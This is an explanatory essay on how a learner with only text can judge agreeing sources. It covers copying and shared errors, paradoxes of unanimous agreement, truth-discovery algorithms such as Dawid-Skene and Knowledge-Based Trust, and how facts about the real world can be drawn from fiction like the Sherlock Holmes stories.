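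The witness model shows how Olsson's result can arise. Suppose two sources agree on one of 100 villages, and two others agree on the answer to a yes-or-no question. Shogenji's measure of coherence is 100 for the village pair and 2 for the yes-or-no pair. If sources know the answer 20% of the time, the more coherent village pair is also more likely to be right, at 87% against 69%. If they know it only 5% of the time, theypes-or-no pair is more likely to be right, at 55% against 28%. Agreement on the village is stronger evidence in both cases, but the village has a prior probability of 1%, compared with 50% for the yes-or-no answer. A measure that ranked the pairs the other way would be wrong about the better-informed sources. Bovens and Hartmann found the same kind of reversal with sets of three claims that are equally probable at the start.

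The theorems are compatible with agreement being evidence. If independent sources each have some credibility, their agreement supports a claim more strongly than any one of them does alone. But no score computed from the claims alone can always rank the more probable set of claims higher. Such a score may still be a reasonable rule of thumb. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, nearly all the established measures gave the higher score to the more probable set in most cases.

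Huemer rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports say. He compares two witnesses who each make a statement once with one witness who makes it twice. The contents are identical, but only the two witnesses corroborate each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that dropping the assumption gives up one of the clearest intuitions behind coherentism. A text-only learner can probably accept this loss, since it has to find out where reports came from anyway.

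### How much copying costs

If there is a 50% chance that the later of the two chronicles' authors copied the village name from the earlier one, the probability that both name the right village is 0.109 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.109), or about 0.060. The probability that both name a particular wrong village is 0.009 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.009), or about 0.0045. The likelihood ratio of the two reports together drops from 147 to 13, and the probability that they are right from 60% to 12%. The earlier chronicle alone gave 11%, so the later one adds almost nothing. About 26 such later chronicles would be needed to provide as much evidence as one independent source.

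Even a small chance of copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. If the chance is 5%, the village named in both reports has a 24% probability of being the right one, and if the chance is 1%, the probability is 43%. Independent guessers so rarely pick the same wrong village that copying soon becomes the most likely explanation for a shared mistake.

Sources are independent if their errors are unrelated once the truth is given. Writers who have never read each other may still not be independent, because they may have believed the same rumour. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt for a second time. A reader who counted the websites that carried such a story would have been counting repetitions of one mistake.

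### Shared errors in manuscripts and Gospels

Agreement alone can't show that one text copied another, because two well-informed writers will also agree. Shared errors are much better evidence of copying. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent writers seldom make the same mistake.

Since the nineteenth century, editors of ancient texts have used shared errors to arrange manuscripts in a family tree, a method associated with the German scholar Karl Lachmann. It works because scribes who copied a faulty manuscript usually copied its faults too. Correct readings that two manuscripts share are weak evidence of how they are related, since both could have inherited them from the original. Editors also discount errors that two scribes could easily make separately, such as jumping from a word to the same word a line below.

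The Bodleian Library in Oxford has a manuscript of the *Discourses* of the Greek philosopher Epictetus in which a stain has made some words illegible. The other known manuscripts leave out those words or the passage around them, so editors concluded that they all descend from the Oxford one. However many of them agree on a reading, they count as only one source for what the text originally said.

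New Testament scholars face the same problem with Matthew, Mark and Luke, which tell many of the same stories in the same order and often in nearly the same Greek words. Most scholars think that Matthew and Luke both used Mark, although a minority puts Matthew first. One sign of copying is an aside, "let the reader understand", which both Mark and Matthew place in the middle of a speech by Jesus. Both also call Herod Antipas a king, which is close to a shared error because he ruled Galilee as a tetrarch, a lower rank. Matthew first introduces him correctly as a tetrarch, then calls him king a few verses later, at the same point in the story where Mark does. The New Testament scholar Mark Goodacre attributes slips like this to fatigue, when a writer who is correcting a source forgets to keep doing so. If he is right, the slip also shows that Matthew copied Mark rather than the reverse.

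Historians of Jesus treat a saying or event as more credible if several independent sources report it, a rule they call multiple attestation. All four Gospels describe the feeding of the five thousand. But if Matthew and Luke took the story from Mark, those three count as one source, and scholars disagree about whether John knew the other Gospels. Jesus's teaching against divorce has better support, because it appears in Mark and also in a letter by Paul that most scholars date earlier than any of the Gospels. Even then, agreement between two independent writers may show only that a story was circulating before either of them wrote, and both could have heard the same mistaken story.

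### Detecting copies by calculation

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned the argument from shared errors into a formula. They compare two sources item by item. In their notation, ε is the probability that an independent source gets an item wrong, n is the number of possible wrong values, and c is the probability that a copier copies a given value instead of supplying its own. Each item then multiplies the odds that one source copied from the other:

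| The two sources give | Odds of copying multiply by | With ε = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| The same false value | (cn + ε − cε)/ε | about 400 |
| Different values | 1 − c | 0.2 |

A learner that starts with a 20% suspicion of copying should raise it only to 61% after finding ten shared true values, but to above 99% if one of the ten is wrong. The factor of 400 for a shared error assumes that all wrong values are equally common, so it is much too high for a popular mistake or an out-of-date fact, which many sources would repeat independently.

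The formula requires knowing which values are false, which is what the learner is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which sources copied and estimating which values are true. They illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. One source has every employer right. Two others copied, with some changes, from a source that has several wrong, so a simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

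At the start, before the program has determined which values are true, it assigns an 87% probability of copying even to the two best sources, because they agree on three scientists. But it assigns 99% to each pair among the three sources that are actually related, so it gives their votes less weight. For one scientist, three matching wrong answers now count as 1.24 votes, against 1.3 for the two sources that have the right employer. Once the program has selected the right answers, the two best sources share only true values, and the probability of copying between them falls to 18%. The probability stays above 95% among the three related sources. The program ends with four of the five employers right, and a version that also scores each source's accuracy gets the fifth.

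Dong and colleagues also tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, covering 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers. Simple voting gave the correct author list for 71% of them, and discounting likely copies raised this to 83%. The bookshops that others copied most were not especially accurate, and a vote among the top ten of these was right only 58% of the time.

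The same researchers tried to defeat their own method by simulating 25 sources, only five of them independent, and adding forgers who all gave the same false answer to one question. If the forgers were plain copies, even a thousand of them could not get the false answer accepted. But four were enough if the original forger was right about everything else and the other three each changed about a fifth of what they copied. An otherwise accurate forger leaves few errors for copies to share, and the version of the method that scores accuracy will trust such a source. A text-only learner is therefore least protected against a lie from a source that is nearly always right.

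### When unanimity should worry a reader

Sources can all share a hidden fault even when none has copied another. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show that unanimous agreement can then reduce confidence. Their main example is a police line-up. In the experiments behind their figures, witnesses identified the culprit 52% of the time when he was present. When he was absent, 80% still picked somebody, so an innocent suspect in a line-up of six has about a 13% chance of being picked by any one witness.

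The researchers then add a 1% chance that the line-up is badly biased, for instance because only the suspect matches the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, their figures give these probabilities of guilt when every witness picks him:

| Witnesses, all agreeing | No possibility of bias | 1% chance of a biased line-up |
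|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 59% |

When every witness identifies the same suspect, confidence in his guilt peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95%. Ten people who each have a 52% chance of recognising a guilty man will almost never all pick him, but ten people at a biased line-up will all pick the suspect about a third of the time. By the tenth identification, bias is therefore the more likely explanation, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. On the same figures, if only five of the ten witnesses pick the suspect, he is about 98% likely to be guilty, because a biased line-up would very rarely produce that split.

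Gunn and colleagues find that even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five agreeing witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. They connect this with an ancient Jewish law that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant in a capital case if all of them voted to convict. They admit that their curves for this court are unlikely to be exactly right, partly because judges talk to one another.

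The effect depends on a fault that produces the same answer whatever the truth is. If witnesses at a biased line-up were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty man than an innocent one, confidence in the suspect's guilt would fall for a while and then rise again as more of them agreed. A text-only learner should therefore ask what could make all its sources agree on a claim even if the claim were false, such as a censor or a common textbook.

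Suppose the learner compares 50 details in the small library's fan guide with the Sherlock Holmes stories and finds that they all agree. Two independent biographers of a real detective who each got 95% of the details right would agree on all 50 less than 1% of the time. A careful writer who copied each detail from the stories with 99% accuracy would match all 50 about 60% of the time. Perfect agreement is therefore about a hundred times more likely if the guide was copied than if it was independent. If the guide also gives Watson one wound in the shoulder and another in the leg, it repeats a slip in the stories that an independent biographer would have no reason to make.

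The guide is good evidence of what the stories say, and a learner could use it to reconstruct a lost story. It adds nothing to the already very weak case for a real detective in Baker Street. What the guide says about the Thames is true, but if its author took that information from Conan Doyle, the learner should not count the guide as further evidence for it.

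## Estimating which sources are reliable and which claims are true at the same time

A learner has to know how often chroniclers are right to work out how strongly agreement between two chronicles supports a claim. Without an answer key, it has to judge sources by whether their claims are true while judging those claims by which sources make them.

Computer scientists call methods that estimate source reliability and the truth of claims together "truth discovery". Because each estimate depends on the other, most of these methods start with a rough guess at the truth, score the sources against it, use the scores to improve the guess, and repeat until nothing changes.

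### Two rounds by hand

Suppose four sources answer five yes/no questions about whether particular English towns had a railway station in 1890.

| Question | Encyclopedia | Newspaper | Almanac | Travel guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A majority vote gives yes, no and yes for the first three questions and ties on the last two. The learner scores each source on the three settled questions, adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. The encyclopedia got all three right, so it scores four out of five, or 0.8. Without the imaginary answers, it would score 100%, and no later evidence could outweigh it.

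The learner then votes again, giving a source with score p the weight log(p/(1 − p)), where log is the natural logarithm. On a yes/no question, p/(1 − p) is the likelihood ratio of that source's answer, and taking logarithms lets the learner add weights instead of multiplying ratios.

| Source | First score | Weight | Second score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
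| Newspaper | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| Almanac | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Travel guide | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.29 | −0.92 |

The travel guide's weight is negative because it has been wrong more often than right, so its "yes" is slight evidence for "no". In the second vote, "no" wins question 4 by 2.77 to 0. It also wins question 5, where the newspaper and almanac's combined weight of 1.79 beats the encyclopedia and travel guide's 0.98. The other answers stay the same. The learner can now score every source on all five questions, giving the second set of scores. A third vote with the new weights changes no answers, so the procedure stops.

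The learner has broken both ties sensibly, but it has also become too confident. The probability of "no" on question 5 rises from 69% in the second vote to 89% in the third, although the learner received no new text. The probability rose because the learner counted the 69% guess as certain when it rescored the sources, giving the newspaper full credit for agreeing with that guess.

### The Dawid and Skene model

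Giving partial credit avoids this mistake. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true answer. Their model assumes that each question has one true answer and gives each source a table of error rates, e(k | c), the probability that the source answers k when the truth is c. A doctor who often misses an illness but seldom reports one that isn't there therefore has two different error rates. The model also includes π(c), the share of questions whose true answer is c. The procedure starts from a rough guess, such as a majority vote, and alternates two steps:

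1. *Estimate the answers.* For each question, the probability that the truth is c is proportional to π(c) multiplied by e(k | c) for every source, where k is the answer that source gave.
2. *Estimate the sources.* For each source, e(k | c) is the share of questions with true answer c on which it answered k. A question that has a 69% probability of being a "no" counts as 0.69 of a "no" and 0.31 of a "yes". The new π(c) is the average probability of c over all the questions.

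On question 5, the newspaper would now get credit for 0.69 of a right answer and the encyclopedia for 0.31. This procedure is an example of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, in which repeating the steps never makes the observed answers less probable under the model. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), which Skene co-wrote, describes an early application. Ten anaesthetists judged from limited data whether each of 200 patients was fit for an operation, and the researchers used a maximum likelihood method to estimate each patient's true category.

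The procedure can still miss the best solution, because it can settle on one that no small change would improve even though a very different one fits better. This cannot happen when the error function is convex and so has only one valley. But Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, prove that no error function for this task can be convex if it distinguishes abler sources from less able ones and also allows for sources that answer at random. The starting guess can therefore affect which solution the learner reaches.

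### Scoring the web

TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2007, applied the same circular estimation to conflicting websites. It scores a site by the average confidence of its claims and calculates a claim's confidence from the scores of the sites that make it. It also adjusts a claim's confidence based on related claims. If one site gives a town's population as 10,000 and another as 9,900, each figure partly supports the other, and a figure of 50,000 counts against both. A simple vote would treat 10,000 and 9,900 as rival answers. Because websites often copy each other, TruthFinder also scales down the combined support for a claim, but it does not identify which sites copied from which.

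Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried the idea on a much larger scale in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 16 extraction programs to collect 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from more than two billion webpages. A page with accuracy A gets the weight log(nA/(1 − A)), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. With n = 1, this is the weight from the railway example. With n = 10, even a page that is right only 20% of the time gets a positive weight, because pages that guess would seldom agree.

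The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did. In one example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five programs of mixed quality read the pages and together report each nationality 12 times, so counting reports gives a tie. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the reliability of the programs as well as the pages. The better programs mostly agree with each other, so the model can attribute many of the Kenyan reports to bad extraction. After recovering what the pages actually contain, it calculates a 99.5% probability that Obama is American, assuming each page is 60% accurate.

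The method produced scores for about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. To check the scores, the researchers sampled 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and examined ten facts from each. They judged 85 of these sites trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, such as the language of every film on a site about Hindi films, and none failed for having too many wrong facts. The check covered only high scorers, so it doesn't measure how many good sites received low scores.

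The scores also differed greatly from PageRank, Google's measure of a page's popularity based on links. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness.

### Why the data cannot choose between a solution and its mirror image

It may seem surprising that a learner can find out how reliable sources are without ever seeing a true answer. If two independent sources are right with probabilities p and q on yes/no questions, then:

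agreement rate − disagreement rate = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Two sources give only one such equation for two unknowns, but three sources give three equations for three unknowns. Suppose that over thousands of questions the encyclopedia and newspaper agree 74% of the time, the encyclopedia and almanac 66%, and the newspaper and almanac 62%. Agreement minus disagreement is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64, where p is the share of questions the encyclopedia gets right. So 2p − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the encyclopedia is right either 90% or 10% of the time.

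Two solutions predict exactly the same rates of agreement among the three sources. In one, the newspaper is right 80% of the time, the almanac 70% and the third source 90%. In the other, they are right 20%, 30% and 10% of the time.

More questions or sources would not help. For any proposed set of true answers, let mₛ be the number of questions on which source s matches them and dₛ the number on which it differs. If source s is right with probability pₛ, the probability of everything the sources wrote is the product, over all sources, of

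pₛ^mₛ × (1 − pₛ)^dₛ

If we reverse every proposed answer and replace every pₛ by 1 − pₛ, matches and mismatches swap, and so do mₛ and dₛ. The term for source s becomes (1 − pₛ)^dₛ × pₛ^mₛ, which is the same as before. The text is therefore explained equally well by assuming that the books are mostly accurate, or that they are mostly inaccurate and every true answer is the opposite.

Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, describe the general version of this problem. With full tables of error rates and m possible categories, every reordering of the categories fits the data equally well, so three categories give six solutions. They also point out that a flat prior, which favours no solution in advance, can't decide between them either.

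The learner needs an anchor, an assumption or information from outside the pattern of answers. Shah and Zhou list three common ones: every source is right at least half the time, the sources are right at least half the time on average, or one particular source is right at least half the time. The railway example violates the first assumption because the travel guide ended with a score of 0.29, but it meets the second, with an average score of 0.61. The majority vote at the start was an implicit anchor. A learner that started from the five opposite answers would have given every source the opposite weight and kept those answers.

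An anchor can be quite weak. Knowing only that the encyclopedia does better than chance is enough to rule out the mirror image. But Walter and Irwig warn that treating one observer, such as a senior doctor, as free of error biases the estimated error rates of all the others. The natural trust in testimony that Thomas Reid described could serve as an anchor, since it amounts to assuming that what people say is usually true. Some known answers would be better. Carpenter (2011) added these to the Dawid and Skene model for judging whether documents were relevant to a search.

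Dong and colleagues tried both kinds of anchor, starting every source at 80% accuracy by default but also testing starting values set from Freebase, a public database of facts. The Freebase values roughly halved the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key for this test, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with Freebase rather than greater accuracy about the world.

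When a question has many possible answers, unreliable sources tend to give different wrong ones, which makes the true answer somewhat easier to identify. This doesn't help when sources give the same wrong answer, as fiction writers do when they share an invented world.

### A library that is mostly fiction

A hypothetical library holds seven books set in the world of Sherlock Holmes, including sequels by later writers and a fan guide, and three reference works. On ten yes/no questions, such as whether a detective called Holmes lived in Baker Street, the seven Holmes books all give one answer and the three reference works all give the other. On five more, such as whether London lies on the Thames, all ten books agree.

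The majority vote accepts the fictional answer to all ten disputed questions. The Holmes books then score 0.94 each and the reference works score 0.35 each, which gives the reference works a negative weight. If only the reference works answer a later question, the learner counts their agreement as evidence against that answer. For example, when all three give 1694 as the year the Bank of England opened, the learner assigns that date a 14% chance of being correct.

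The procedure has worked as intended and found the world that most of the books describe. The assumption that most sources are right more often than chance does not hold in the learner's world, though it does in the one these books describe. Giving sources partial credit, as Dawid and Skene do, would not help because the seven books never disagree with one another.

The learner could count the seven books as one source, since they all depend on Conan Doyle, and the reference works would then win by three votes to one. But it would need to know where the books came from. If it judges only by how often the texts agree, the three reference works also look like a single source, because they describe the same real world, and the vote is tied.

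*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) studies the same difficulty with language models as the sources. Thirteen AI agents, built on five families of fairly small models, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The six agents built on one Llama model were the largest group and the least accurate, at 43 to 49%, while four agents built on Qwen models were right 76 to 83% of the time. Established truth-discovery methods treated the Llama agents' agreement as a sign of reliability, ranked them highest, and did worse than a simple majority vote.

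Her method reduces each agent's weight according to the size of its group, so each group counts for about one vote. It identifies groups either by the agents' underlying model or by how often they agree. Without using any known answers, it raised accuracy from 62.4% for majority voting to 71.6% on 160 questions, and from 67.4% to 70.7% on a larger set of 10,000.

She also tried detecting groups by their shared errors, a method that works well on manuscripts. It failed when the dependent group was the majority, because the group's answers then determined the program's current estimate of what is true, and the program counted the group's shared errors as correct.

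The improvement also depended on which group was largest. Berti-Equille repeated the comparison on 2,852 smaller selections of agents across four sets of questions. Reducing the weight of groups helped when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when it was the strongest. She found no statistic computed from the answers alone that could distinguish the two cases. But on three of the four sets, using just 20 known answers to pick the best agent was more accurate than every method she tested for combining agents.

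Some recent work with language models avoids scoring sources. *CoVer* (2026) checks a claim by modelling consensus among conflicting evidence instead of the credibility of its sources. This makes sense for sources with no track record, but agreement among Sherlock Holmes books would presumably still lead the method to accept fictional claims as true.

A text-only learner can check a few claims for itself by redoing a sum, testing a proof, or working out which day of the week a date fell on. If a source often gets these wrong, the learner can tell that it is careless, no matter how many other books agree with it. Passing these checks doesn't show that a source is factual, though, because a novelist can also match dates to the right weekdays.

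### A source can be reliable on one subject only

The Holmes stories are reliable about London's streets but not about its residents. Suppose a story gets 19 of 20 yes/no questions right about streets and only one of 20 right about residents. With a single score, its accuracy would be one half and its weight zero, so the learner would ignore everything in the story. With separate scores, and the same imaginary answers as before, the story's weight is 2.30 on streets and −2.30 on residents. The learner can then treat the story's claims about streets as probably true and its claims about residents as probably false.

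The more sources a method rates separately, the less evidence it has about each. Dong and colleagues found that more than a billion webpages yielded only one fact each, far too little to judge a page by. One version of their method starts by treating each type of fact on a page, such as dates of birth, as a separate source. If a source has fewer than five facts, the program merges it with facts of the same type elsewhere on the site, and if there are still too few, with the rest of the site. This merging improved the estimates when every source started at the same default accuracy.

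*A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) goes further and gives every pairing of a source and a question its own probability of a right answer. This creates as many unknowns as there are answers, so the model needs another assumption to be useful. It assumes that the sources can be ranked so that a better source is at least as likely to be right on every question. This allows for hard and easy questions, but it excludes cases such as a novelist who is more reliable than an encyclopedist about a city's streets but less reliable about who lives there.

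The learner also has to determine the boundaries between subjects. Google's programs used types of fact that Freebase had already defined, but these may not separate what an author knew from what he made up. For example, the single address "221B Baker Street" combines a real street with an invented number, since the street's numbers did not go as high as 221 when Conan Doyle wrote the stories.

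## What can be learned about the real world from fiction

A novelist leaves most of a story's world unstated and relies on readers to fill it in. Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, but readers assume he does. In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) asked what makes such unstated claims true in a story. He gave two answers, one based on what the real world is like and the other on what the author's community believed about it.

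Lewis reasoned from the world to the story, but a text-only learner needs to reason in the other direction. If readers complete the Holmes stories with facts about Victorian London, a learner can work out some of those facts from what must be true for the stories to make sense. Carrying a claim from fiction into one's beliefs about the real world is called export.

### Lewis's two analyses

Lewis assumes that a storyteller pretends to report known facts. He then considers possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and picks out those where somebody tells the same story as known fact. Holmes has two nostrils in some of these worlds and three in others, because the text allows both. The two analyses are different ways of choosing among them:

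1. *The world as it is.* A claim is true in the story if some world where the story is known fact and the claim is true differs less from the actual world, on balance, than any world where the story is known fact and the claim is false.
2. *The world as the community believed it to be.* The comparison is the same, but it starts from the worlds that fit what people in the author's community openly believed. A claim has to win the comparison from every one of those worlds.

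A belief is open in this sense if nearly everybody holds it and nearly everybody knows that the others do. Conan Doyle never wrote that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, but this is true in the stories under both analyses, because Baker Street really is nearer to Paddington and Londoners knew it.

The analyses differ when the community was ignorant or wrong about the real world. Lewis imagines that purple gnomes are hiding in odd corners of the actual world. On the first analysis, they would also be hiding in Holmes's world, which seems absurd. On the second, they would not be, because Conan Doyle's readers did not believe in purple gnomes.

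### Did Holmes solve the case of the speckled band?

In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that Dr Roylott killed one stepdaughter, and is trying to kill the other, with a venomous snake that he sends through a ventilator and down a bell-rope. The snake has to climb the rope to get back to him. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes an objection by the zoologist Carl Gans, who took the snake to be a Russell's viper. This viper is not a constrictor and cannot grip a rope to climb it. Gans concluded that either the snake reached its victim by some other route or the case remains open.

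If Lewis's first analysis is correct, Gans is right that Holmes bungled the case. Lewis observed that the story never quite says that Holmes's explanation was correct, and a world in which Holmes made a mistake is presumably closer to the actual one than a world in which vipers can climb ropes. On the second analysis, Holmes solved the case, because few Victorians knew how vipers move and so no shared belief conflicted with his explanation.

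Franzén's *Fictional truth* (2021) defends a version of the first analysis on which Holmes still succeeds. Watson ends by calling his account the true facts of Roylott's death. If readers take Watson to be reliable, as they normally do, his account of the snake is part of what the story communicates, so vipers in that world can do things that real ones can't.

Conan Doyle calls the animal a "swamp adder" and never mentions Russell's viper. In a discussion on the San Diego Natural History Museum's site, the herpetologist Laurence Klauber argued that no Indian snake fits the description. Holmes finds the snake coiled round the dead man's brow like a yellow band, but an adult Russell's viper weighs four or five pounds and would have covered his whole face. If Conan Doyle made up the species, its climbing is not a mistake about any real snake.

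A text-only learner would need to know how vipers move before it could use the first analysis to decide whether Holmes was right. The second analysis is easier to reverse. Conan Doyle evidently expected magazine readers in 1892 to accept a snake that climbs a rope, so they probably had no firm belief that snakes can't. This is only weak evidence about what snakes can actually do.

### Rival principles and their problems

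Literary theory has a principle similar to Lewis's first analysis. *Fiction, Non-Factuals and the Principle of Minimal Departure* (Ryan, 1980) proposed that readers take any alternative world to be as close as possible to the reality they know. Ryan applied this to dreams, wishes and counterfactual statements as well as to fiction. The principle describes most novels well. Even the world of Harry Potter, an example from the forum post *Fictional Thinking and Real Thinking*, has mostly the same geography and cities as the real one, and very similar people.

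The philosopher Kendall Walton later gave simplified versions of Lewis's two analyses their usual names. Under the Reality Principle, an unstated claim is true in a story if it would have been true had the story's events really happened. Under the Mutual Belief Principle, it is true in the story if it would have been true had those events happened in a world that was as the author's community believed it to be.

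Walton's best-known example is a storyteller in a society where everybody believes the Earth is flat. The storyteller describes sailors who venture far out to sea but does not mention the danger of falling off the edge, because the audience already has it in mind. The Reality Principle seems to make the Earth in this story round, so the sailors were never in danger of falling off. Franzén replies that if the storyteller implies there is an edge, then the edge is part of the story, just as an unspoken implication is part of a conversation. If the storyteller does not imply an edge, Franzén sees no reason to deny that the Earth in the story is round.

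The Mutual Belief Principle has the opposite problem. Walton pointed out that if a society believed slavery was just, the principle would make slavery just in its stories, even those unrelated to it. Friend (2017) adds in *The real foundation of fictional worlds* that shared beliefs are too sparse to complete a detailed story. A reader of Hilary Mantel's novel *Wolf Hall* who wonders about an event the characters mention should look up Tudor history, because a poll of Mantel's contemporaries would reveal little about it.

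These objections matter less to a learner that reasons backwards from a story to the society that produced it. It can treat the flat-Earth story as evidence that the storyteller's society believed the Earth had an edge, and stories that take slavery for granted as evidence that their authors' society accepted it. Concluding that a society's beliefs were true is a separate inference, which fails in both cases.

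Genre conventions are a problem for both principles. Lewis imagined a tale about a dragon called Scrulch in which nobody mentions fire. Readers will assume that Scrulch breathes fire, although no real animal does and nobody believes that one does. Similarly, zombies in traditional films cannot run, even if no character says so. Franzén doubts that these are real counterexamples, because anybody who thinks that dragons would breathe fire if they existed will also think that Scrulch does. He adds that if genre conventions do shape what is true in a story, a defender of the Reality Principle can count them as part of what the author communicates.

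Friend prefers to start from what she calls the Reality Assumption, that everything really true is also true in a story unless the work excludes it. This resembles the Reality Principle but avoids a problem with asking what would have happened if the story were true. In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the Earth is a supercomputer built for intelligent mice. If that were true, almost anything else might be different too, including human psychology. Yet readers easily understand the hero's reactions. Under Friend's assumption, they drop the facts about planets that Adams contradicts and keep the facts about people.

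On Friend's view, it is true in Voltaire's *Candide*, published in 1759, that an earthquake struck California in 1906. The obvious objection is that this puts too much into every story. Friend accepts that such facts are true in the story, but argues that a work only invites readers to imagine them if the question comes up, and never obliges them to. Mentioning the earthquake when describing *Candide* would be odd, but it would be just as odd to mention particle physics when describing Gibbon's history of Rome, and nobody doubts that Gibbon's Romans obeyed the laws of physics.

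Friend's view helps with export because it treats departures from reality as local. A learner that finds a talking frog in a fairy tale can reject the frog's speech and still keep what the tale implies about wells. But the assumption also lets readers bring facts into a story that they could not have learned from it. Franzén's example is Katerina Ivanovna, who has consumption in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. Her illness is presumably due to the tuberculosis bacterium, which nobody had discovered when Dostoevsky wrote the novel. A learner could find out from the book what the disease looks like, since Dostoevsky knew that, but not that a bacterium causes it.

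### Sorting a story's claims before exporting them

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, describes the simplest arrangement that lets readers export truths from a story to the real world. An author and readers may share an understanding that what is true in the fiction, at least on general questions, will match what the author believes. If the author is also well informed, readers can learn about the world by working out what is true in the story. Lewis notes that such an understanding could even cover particular people, as in an insider's political exposé with characters called "Nicksen" and "Hague".

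No author states these terms on the page, so a learner has to guess which claims they cover. It can begin by asking why the author included each claim. For "The Speckled Band", the answers might look like this:

| Kind of claim | Example | Author's reason to invent it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental setting | Trains run from Waterloo Station to Leatherhead | Almost none |
| Plot device | A snake climbs a bell-rope | Strong, since the murder depends on it |
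| Genre convention | The villain dies by his own weapon | Readers of such stories enjoy it |

One useful test is to change a claim and see whether the story still works. If Holmes caught his train at a different station, nothing else in the plot would have to change, so Conan Doyle had no reason to write anything except what he believed. The murder method, however, depends on the snake being able to climb, so he had a reason to write that whether or not he believed it. A genre convention may pass this test, because an author can often remove it without spoiling the plot. Comparing many books makes a convention easier to recognise, since it recurs in one type of story and is rare elsewhere.

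Names of particular people and places are an exception. Roylott's village, Stoke Moran, is as incidental as the railway line, but Conan Doyle made it up. Authors routinely invent places and set them among real ones. In *Things Fall Apart*, Chinua Achebe placed the invented village of Umuofia near the real Nigerian city of Onitsha. It is usually safer for a learner to conclude that real villages had markets and quarrels like those in a novel than that the novel's village existed.

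A plot can also depend on true facts. Holmes becomes suspicious when he pulls a bell-rope and finds that it isn't attached to a bell. Conan Doyle could use this as a clue only because his readers knew that people pulled such ropes to call a servant. Similarly, the Grimms don't explain why the princess in "The Frog Prince" needs a frog to fetch her golden ball from a well, but the story makes no sense unless people have trouble reaching the bottoms of wells. A learner can therefore trust the background facts a plot depends on more than the details it adds. These facts may be the most valuable part of fiction for a learner that has only text, because encyclopedia writers rarely mention anything so obvious.

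The learner also has to separate the author's beliefs from the narrator's. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he is sinning when he helps Jim escape from slavery, but Twain clearly disagrees. Lewis's example is a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts that he is the best at everything, and it is true in the song that he is lying. Lewis could not explain exactly how a singer who pretends to be a liar differs from one who pretends to be an honest man with the skills he claims. García-Carpintero argues in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that the answer depends on what the author is doing in writing the fiction, and that a narrator's pretended report cannot settle it. The learner therefore has to weigh a boast against the rest of the work, and will sometimes misjudge it.

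Claims that are each true in a story may not be true together. Lewis came to think that in the Holmes stories, it is true that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both places, because he had only one wound. A learner that combined the two claims would conclude something that isn't true even in the fiction.

### How much is a setting detail worth?

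Suppose that an author keeps an incidental detail from the author's own world with probability 0.95, and is right about such details with probability 0.9. These figures are illustrative. The probability that both conditions hold is then:

0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, or about 0.86

For a plot device that the author takes from the real world only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.36. The true figures would be slightly higher, because an invented or mistaken detail is occasionally right by chance. These figures also apply only to the author's world, so the learner still needs the shared-world assumption to use them.

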